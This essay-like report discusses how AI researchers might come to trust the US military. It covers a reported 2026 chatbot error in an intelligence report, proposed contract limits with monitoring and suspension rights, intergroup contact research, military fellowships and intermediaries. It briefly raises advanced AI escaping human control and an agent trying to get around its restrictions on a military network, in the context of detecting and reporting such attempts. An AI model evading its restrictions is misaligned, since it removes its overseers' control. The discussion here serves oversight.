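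### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynet's summary of their story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

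The public learned of this months later, from press reports that cited unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. It told The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports "as a matter of policy" and that it was committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). It would presumably have said the same if the story were false, so the reply does not help researchers decide whether to believe the story.

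Without an official account, people have had to guess how serious the incident was. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, suggests that it could have led to human extinction, although no boarding took place. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted in October that nobody had independently verified the account, but its headline placed the incident in September instead of spring.

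To prevent a similar error, an engineer would need to know which model the analyst used, what the analyst asked it and how officials caught the error. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that, according to officials familiar with the systems, the government has no single standard for checking information that AI produces. If the Pentagon had published the details itself, it would have warned developers that a familiar format can make a chatbot's guess look reliable, and the warning would have been more credible because the details were embarrassing. The Pentagon could also have pointed out that human checking caught the error, although rather late.

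A disclosure rule is informative only if it specifies in advance which accidents the military will report and how soon. Otherwise officials can publish the minor ones and hide the serious ones. The US Air Force already has a procedure for aircraft crashes that could serve as a model. It runs a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate accident investigation whose report it can release. However, a military that follows a disclosure rule will seem more accident-prone than one that hides its mistakes, until people learn to be suspicious of the second.

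### Turner's rules for military AI

Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, tried to write contract terms that would hold even if nobody involved was especially trustworthy. He published them as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), in a form any AI company could adopt.

Turner proposes two limits. First, a company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. He defines "appropriate" more fully than the Pentagon does. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about the target and the risk to bystanders. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate breaks the rule, even if someone approves each one. Automatic defence against incoming weapons is exempt. Second, governments may not use the AI to search bulk data, including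 data they have bought, for suspects. They may use it to analyse someone they already have specific grounds to investigate.

Turner matches the limits to what the company can observe. A use that might involve either limit has to run where the company can monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. On a network with no outside connection, the customer gets only a model built for one task, such as translation, with its other abilities removed as far as possible. Its licence expires after a year. Someone might restore the missing abilities, so Turner asks only that doing so not be worthwhile.

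A contract for "all lawful use" would also require the government to show the company the legal opinions behind its plans, and a neutral auditor chosen by both sides would verify compliance. Inside the company, a seven-member body would review contracts. It would include four AI researchers, two people from the teams that deal with government customers, and one outside expert, perhaps in the law of war. Only two or three members would hold top-secret clearances, so that secrecy rules could not prevent the whole body from speaking out.

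The review body could not block a contract. The chief executive could override its findings, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would give the number of overrides. An employee could ask whether her own project complied, and could leave the project without penalty if executives had overridden a finding against it. To change or abolish the body, the company would have to give its AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

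Many of these promises come from the company rather than the military, so they would do more to reassure Google's employees about Google than to reassure a professor elsewhere about the Pentagon. The professor also would not receive the yearly report. A government that agreed to the auditor and the legal disclosures would still reveal something about itself, because those terms would hinder an unrestrained military much more than a restrained one. No government has had the chance to accept or refuse them, because Google signed its deal without adopting Turner's rules.

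Turner's underlying disagreement with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is about whether to rely on structures or people. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he quotes Hassabis as doubting that a governance board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that an executive faces the same crunch with more money at stake and nobody watching. But his own plan depends on one person, the chief scientist, who appoints the review body. Jeff Dean, who held that post at Google, left within months of Turner's proposal. Turner had provided for this by letting the body's chair take over the chief scientist's powers, but a chair without Dean's standing might have found it harder to resist the chief executive.

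### Secrecy, successors and control of operations

Some secrecy is legitimate, since an enemy could exploit a full account of how jamming confuses the colonel's model. She could publish the failure rate without the method, or wait until the army had replaced the model. Either would make the results less useful to researchers. Cleared inspectors could see everything immediately, but their colleagues would have to accept a verdict they could not check, and the government could withdraw the clearance of an inspector who annoyed it. Turner proposes that the yearly report record where classification limited a review.

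Governments have accepted inspectors less friendly than AI researchers. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States let Soviet inspectors live near a rocket-motor plant in Utah and check what left its gates, because American inspectors got the same access to a Soviet plant. AI researchers have no plant to open in exchange, and a missile is much easier to see than a query to a chatbot. Still, officials who say that secrecy rules out any inspection are making a stronger claim than their predecessors made about nuclear weapons.

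The missile treaty also shows that a later government can abandon a promise. It lasted for three decades under five presidents before the Trump administration withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Similar notice would help AI researchers if it gave them time to stop supplying new work, although it would not let them recover a model the military already had. Published test results are harder for a successor to undo than promises. A new defence secretary can stop releasing results, but researchers will still have the old ones and will notice when new ones fail to appear.

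Officials' refusal to give outsiders a say in operations is harder to overcome. A commander who fears losing a model mid-offensive will not accept Turner's 72-hour suspension, even with missile defence exempt. One possible compromise would let inspectors examine records afterwards but not interrupt operations. An unrestrained military might still refuse to sign, because it would expect to lose researchers' cooperation once the inspectors reported. But inspecting records afterwards would not help anyone harmed before the report, and it fails if the military no longer needs the researchers by the time the report comes out.

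Osgood's method would let the Pentagon begin without settling all of this. It could announce that in six months it will publish the failure rates of one logistics system, do so on time, and invite university researchers to repeat the tests. If the researchers did, the Pentagon could move on to an intelligence tool and then to a rule on disclosing accidents.

The first step would be easy enough for almost any military to take, so researchers should not give much in return. Suppose a military adopts the limit in the earlier example in five equal steps, and that a restrained military loses 0.4 with each step while an unrestrained one loses 2. If researchers offer cooperation worth 1 after each step, the restrained military has a net gain of 0.6 per step, while the unrestrained one would have a net loss of 1 and has no reason to start. If researchers instead offer all 5 after the first step,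 the unrestrained military can take that step, make a net gain of 3 and stop.

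## Personal contact, joint research and intermediaries

University researchers invited to repeat the Pentagon's tests would have to work with the officers who ran them. Many people expect such contact to build trust by itself. A professor who knows the armed forces only from the news might think better of them after sharing a laboratory with a major for a year, and the major might stop assuming that professors leak secrets.

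### Allport's conditions

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between two groups would reduce prejudice if they met as equals, shared a goal, cooperated to reach it, and had the support of authorities, law or custom. He feared that contact on unequal terms might only confirm the hierarchy between them.

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people. People with more contact were usually less prejudiced, but the average correlation was about −0.21, so contact explained only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was stronger in programmes that aimed to meet Allport's conditions (−0.29) than elsewhere (−0.20), so the conditions seem to help but not to be essential.

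These figures may overstate the effect of contact. Paluck and colleagues (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, note that 95 percent of the studies did not assign contact at random, so part of the correlation could come from tolerant people seeking each other out. Pettigrew and Tropp had checked for this and found a stronger link among people who had no choice about the contact. But later experiments have found effects smaller than the correlation of −0.21, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found an average effect of 0.29 across 61 experiments, and about 0.15 in those registered in advance. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, used only the main outcomes of 41 registered experiments and found an effect of about 0.1.

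AI researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73 out of 3 in 2019, and the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.75. If they had all met an officer under good conditions, and contact raised trust by as much as it lowers prejudice, the average would rise to about 0.8 by Lowe's estimate and 0.95 by Clochard's overall estimate. Both are still below 1, the score for "not too much" trust.

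Distrust also differs from prejudice because it may be justified. If a year with a friendly major leads a researcher to forget that the major's department broke a promise, contact has succeeded by the psychologists' measure but made her judgement worse. Contact helps most when the distrust rests on a mistake, such as the belief that no officer understands machine learning.

Keeping military officials and AI researchers apart may itself do harm. In one experiment that Paluck and colleagues describe, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took a 16-week computer course, some in mixed classes and some only with men of their own religion. Mixing did not change their prejudices, but the men in mixed classes discriminated less than those in separate classes, apparently because the separate classes had increased discrimination.

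### Funders and grantees

Allport's conditions hold only partly between a defence agency and the researchers it funds. The two sides have unequal status, since a programme manager can end a professor's grant and she has no such power over him. The manager and the professor cooperate, and they may share the goal of a vision system that works in dust, although he wants it for a war that she may oppose. The university probably supports the arrangement because it brings in money, but some of her colleagues may not.

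The inequality also makes it hard to tell whether contact has worked. A grantee who hopes for another grant has a reason to speak well of her funder, and so does a laboratory head whose students depend on the money. CSET found that people who had worked on Pentagon contracts viewed such work more favourably than others did, but they may have held that view before they took the contracts.

A shared goal may matter less than Allport thought. Clochard found that contact had smaller effects in experiments where the groups had more of a common goal, perhaps because researchers write up an experiment without one only when its results are striking. Effects were larger when authorities supported the contact. If this applies to armed forces, a defence secretary's attitude to universities could matter more than how well a joint project is designed.

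### The Defense Innovation Board's consultation

In July 2018, weeks after Google decided to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, a panel of outside advisers. Inside Defense reported that the board planned its consultation while employees at several technology companies still opposed military AI work. According to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019), the resulting guidance was partly an attempt to reassure the public and potential partners in Silicon Valley.

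The Defense Innovation Board met experts privately at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019. It had also planned a public session at each university, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the one at Harvard. The board's *AI Principles* explains that it sought people with differing levels of support for the Pentagon. Participants included Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI; Yann LeCun of Facebook; an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; and Lucy Suchman, who had opposed military computing since the 1980s. Several others asked the board to withhold their names, which suggests they thought talking to the Pentagon might harm their reputations.

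The private sessions at least allowed discussion. At one of the Defense Innovation Board's public meetings, members of the public had two minutes each to speak, and board members were not allowed to respond (Defense Innovation Board minutes, 2020). The two groups were far from meeting as equals, though the board, as a federal committee, may have had procedural reasons for these rules.

The Pentagon adopted the board's five principles in 2020 with some rewording. Nobody seems to have measured whether the consultation raised trust, and most of the AI professionals CSET surveyed that spring had never heard of the principles. The board itself concluded that the Pentagon was "a deeply ethical organization". A sceptic might take this as a sign that the board had grown too close to its client, but the consultation does not seem to have silenced its critics. Suchman later co-wrote the article that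 described Pentagon grants as enlistment, and Amodei refused the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026.

### Officers in universities

A military fellow spends much longer with researchers than a visiting board does. Since 1958 the US Air Force has sent selected officers to civilian institutions for a year. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perry, a special operations pilot, spent his year at Georgia Tech, where he studied whether commanders could trust language models. The Air Force published his paper in 2026 with a note that the opinions were his own, so researchers can read and dispute an officer's view of how to judge a model.

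The front matter of Perry's paper calls such fellows "visiting military ambassadors". They are supposed to explain and promote Air Force policy to their hosts, and to tell the Air Force about new developments and opinions at the institution. A fellow can be honest in this role, but his hosts know that he represents the Air Force. He would probably win more trust by admitting that a policy was wrong than by defending every policy, but the job description encourages him to defend them. Perry's host was a school of international affairs, so he may not have had daily contact with people who build AI.

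The Pentagon has since closed many of these places. On 27 February 2026, the day its ultimatum to Anthropic expired, Pete Hegseth cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting with the next academic year. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists seven at MIT, five at Carnegie Mellon, and others at the think tanks CSIS and CNAS, through which ideas often pass between soldiers and civilians.

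Hegseth worried about influence in the other direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his complaint that too many officers sent to Harvard "came back looking too much like Harvard". He accused MIT and its peers of "woke indoctrination", according to The Tech's *Pentagon to cut senior officer fellowship programs at MIT, other top schools* (2026). An MIT spokesperson replied that the university had commissioned more than 12,000 officers and was "honestly surprised".

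The memo listed 21 possible replacements, including the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech. The Pentagon chose them partly for "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Officers who go only to institutions that rarely criticise the Pentagon will meet fewer researchers who distrust it. The Army's AI Integration Center is at Carnegie Mellon, and Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, could not find out how the decision would affect the center.

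### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technologists lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the military contractor Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. They advise the Army part-time and can keep their civilian jobs. The Army said it hoped to "inspire more tech pros to serve" (*Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025).

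*Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (El País, 2026) reports that many soldiers resented the appointments. The executives had trained for about four weeks, while an officer usually needs 15 to 20 years to reach that rank. Critics also noted that some of the executives' companies held Pentagon contracts. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that ethics watchdogs again asked about conflicts of interest when three more executives joined in June 2026.

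One of the three was Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. AI researchers might listen to a warning from him because he has worked in their field. But Detachment 201 exists to advise generals, and its stated tasks do not include carrying safety messages to researchers. The U.S. Army (2026) says that the first four influenced its analysis of munitions supplies and its plans for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but it does not report any effect on researchers' trust. A researcher who already suspects that AI companies and the Pentagon are too close is unlikely to be reassured by seeing an AI executive in military uniform.

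### Published research and go-betweens

Joint research can be useful even to people who trust neither partner. In a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, DARPA paid companies and universities to study inputs designed to fool machine-learning models, such as a patterned sticker that makes a camera misidentify an object. In 2021 DARPA publicly released some of the resulting software and data. A researcher who dislikes the Pentagon can use the software to test her own model. She may come to respect the people who wrote it, but nobody seems to have surveyed its users about this. Such research is also a kind of safety message, since it shows people a hazard and lets them test for it.

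When the Pentagon cannot publish research, a person or organization trusted by both sides needs to vouch for it. Such an intermediary could examine the colonel's secret test results and tell researchers whether her warning was sound. The American group JASON has done similar work since 1960. Its members are mostly academic scientists, many with security clearances, and they study questions that the government sets. In a 2017 study for the Pentagon, JASON said publicly that the usual methods of verifying software might not work on modern AI, which could be an obstacle to military use.

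JASON also shows how fragile an intermediary's position can be. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with the group end, and the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons had to step in to keep the group going. An intermediary that relies on one customer may hesitate to deliver bad news, but without any customer in the government it may never see the secret results.

A retired officer such as Jack Shanahan, who has publicly questioned the Pentagon's testing, could also pass warnings to researchers. But his knowledge becomes more out of date each year, and some researchers will remember him only for running Maven. Other retired officers work for arms companies, so an audience will want to know who pays them.

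Independent institutes can protect serving officials who would not speak openly. The Institute for Security and Technology did this by keeping its survey answers confidential, but it could not make the respondents' evidence public. Researchers need a go-between who has checked what an official said, so one who only repeats it adds little.

### When contact becomes recruitment

In 2007 the US Army began attaching small teams that included social scientists to its brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq to help commanders understand local people. Supporters of this programme, the Human Terrain System, expected it to save lives. A colonel in Afghanistan told The New York Times that his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since the social scientists arrived, though other things could have caused the fall.

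The executive board of the American Anthropological Association disapproved of the programme that autumn. Anthropologists are supposed to avoid harming the people they study and to obtain their free consent. A villager can hardly refuse to talk to someone who arrives with armed soldiers, and an anthropologist cannot be sure that nobody will use the villager's answers to choose a target. The board also feared that people would suspect anthropologists who did not work with the Army. A commission of the association rejected the programme in stronger terms in 2009. Attacks killed three of the programme's social scientists, and the Army ended it in 2014.

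The programme brought a few social scientists closer to soldiers but made many others more hostile. Experiments on contact would miss the second effect, because they seldom measure people who only observe the contact. If 20 AI researchers enjoyed working with the Pentagon and 2,000 concluded that it was taking over their field, the Pentagon would have lost trust overall.

The anthropologists' main objection, that researchers would betray the villagers they studied, does not apply to AI researchers who repeat a reliability test, but the worry about recruitment does. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that the Army is extending direct commissions to technologists early in their careers, who will join as lieutenants and captains. Harper (2026), in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*, describes a similar plan for the Navy Reserve. Recruiting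 openly is not dishonest, but a student who goes to a workshop on AI safety and leaves with an application form may reasonably question the workshop's purpose.

Some AI researchers think their field should engage with the military to help regulate its use of AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a NeurIPS conference paper, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that general principles about human control can't be used to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar terrain, or to determine how much an update can change it before it needs new tests. Defence officials wrote most of the early rules without much technical advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want AI researchers to help at every stage of regulation.

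The proposal would give special oversight to any weapon system that relies on modern AI to choose targets or advise on lethal force, even if a human makes the final decision. Researchers would help an international body set and revise standards for testing such systems. Each government would run the tests with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal military secrets. Outsiders would know the standards but would have to take the government's word that a system had met them.

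In 2024, Simmons-Edler warned against fusing civilian and military research. The 2025 paper repeats the warning, although one of its leading authors, Paul Lushenko, works at the US Army War College. It asks universities to disclose military funding, to keep military staff, models and money separate from civilian ones, and to let students enter classified work only if they have clearly chosen to. Lushenko and his co-authors were able to criticise Pentagon policy together, which may be a better example of contact between equals than any of the Pentagon's own programmes.

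### Safeguards against capture

A defender of joint research would say that good terms can prevent capture, in which researchers come to serve their funder's interests at the expense of their own judgement. If a grant guarantees the right to publish, the Pentagon cannot suppress an unwelcome result. American policy has supported this since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If the money passes through a civilian agency, other scientists can choose the projects. And if researchers can criticise the military without losing their grants, their praise is more credible.

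The anthropologists tried to get the second safeguard in 2008, when the Pentagon set up the Minerva Research Initiative to fund unclassified social science. The American Anthropological Association asked the Pentagon to route the money through civilian science agencies. The National Science Foundation ran one round of grants, but the Pentagon kept control of most of the programme. In 2025 it stopped funding Minerva's research, and the right to publish is of little use to a team that can no longer pay anyone to do the work.

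Even when a grant has good terms, the funder chooses the subject. A researcher may be free to publish anything she finds about how drones operate in dust and still never ask whether the drones should exist. She may also keep quiet without being threatened, because she hopes to renew her grant. Hegseth's fellowship criteria make this more likely, since universities can lose their ties to the Pentagon over public opposition. The safeguards therefore work best for researchers who could afford to lose the money.

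### From one officer to the institution

Premise 5 requires trust to carry over from the officers a researcher meets to the department they work for. The evidence is mixed. Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact had nearly the same effect on attitudes toward the whole group as toward the people met, and Clochard also found effects on both. Lowe found that contact had a larger effect on attitudes toward the people met. A researcher who likes a major can also decide that the major is unlike other soldiers, and the major will move to another post within a few years.

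Whether a researcher's trust in a colonel should carry over to her successor depends on what he has learned. If she is honest because of her character, her honesty is little evidence about her successor. But if she published embarrassing test results, her superiors' response gives him some evidence about whether they reward candor, as they would by promoting her, or punish it, as they would by sidelining her. The department's treatment of officers who admit failures is therefore better evidence about the department than the officers' own courtesy.

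### From reliability to advanced AI

Trust may also not carry over from one subject to another. Suppose the colonel's reports about jamming have been right for years, and she now warns that advanced AI may escape human control. Her record is good evidence that she is honest, but she has learned about radios and language models in the field, and she may know no more than her audience about the risk of AI escaping control.

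In the earlier calculation, a researcher who was 90 percent sure that an official was honest raised his estimate of the chance of a fault from 20 to 58 percent after a warning. Suppose that an honest official knows less about loss of control. He would warn of it 60 percent of the time if the danger was real and 40 percent of the time if it was not, compared with 90 and 10 percent in the earlier calculation. A self-serving official would still warn 70 percent of the time in either case.

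The chance of a warning is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61 if the danger is real, and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43 if it is not. A warning raises the researcher's belief that the danger is real from 20 percent to only 26 percent (0.122 ÷ 0.466). This is about the same as the 27 percent a sceptic reached after an official he distrusted warned him about an ordinary fault. The figures are again invented, but they show that trusting an officer's honesty may do little to make her warnings more convincing when they fall outside her expertise.

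The two subjects overlap. An office that tests whether AI agents stay within their assigned tasks on a military network is studying reliability, and it may also be the first to see an agent try to get around its restrictions. If the colonel ran that office, she could report what the agent did and let specialists decide what it meant for more capable systems.
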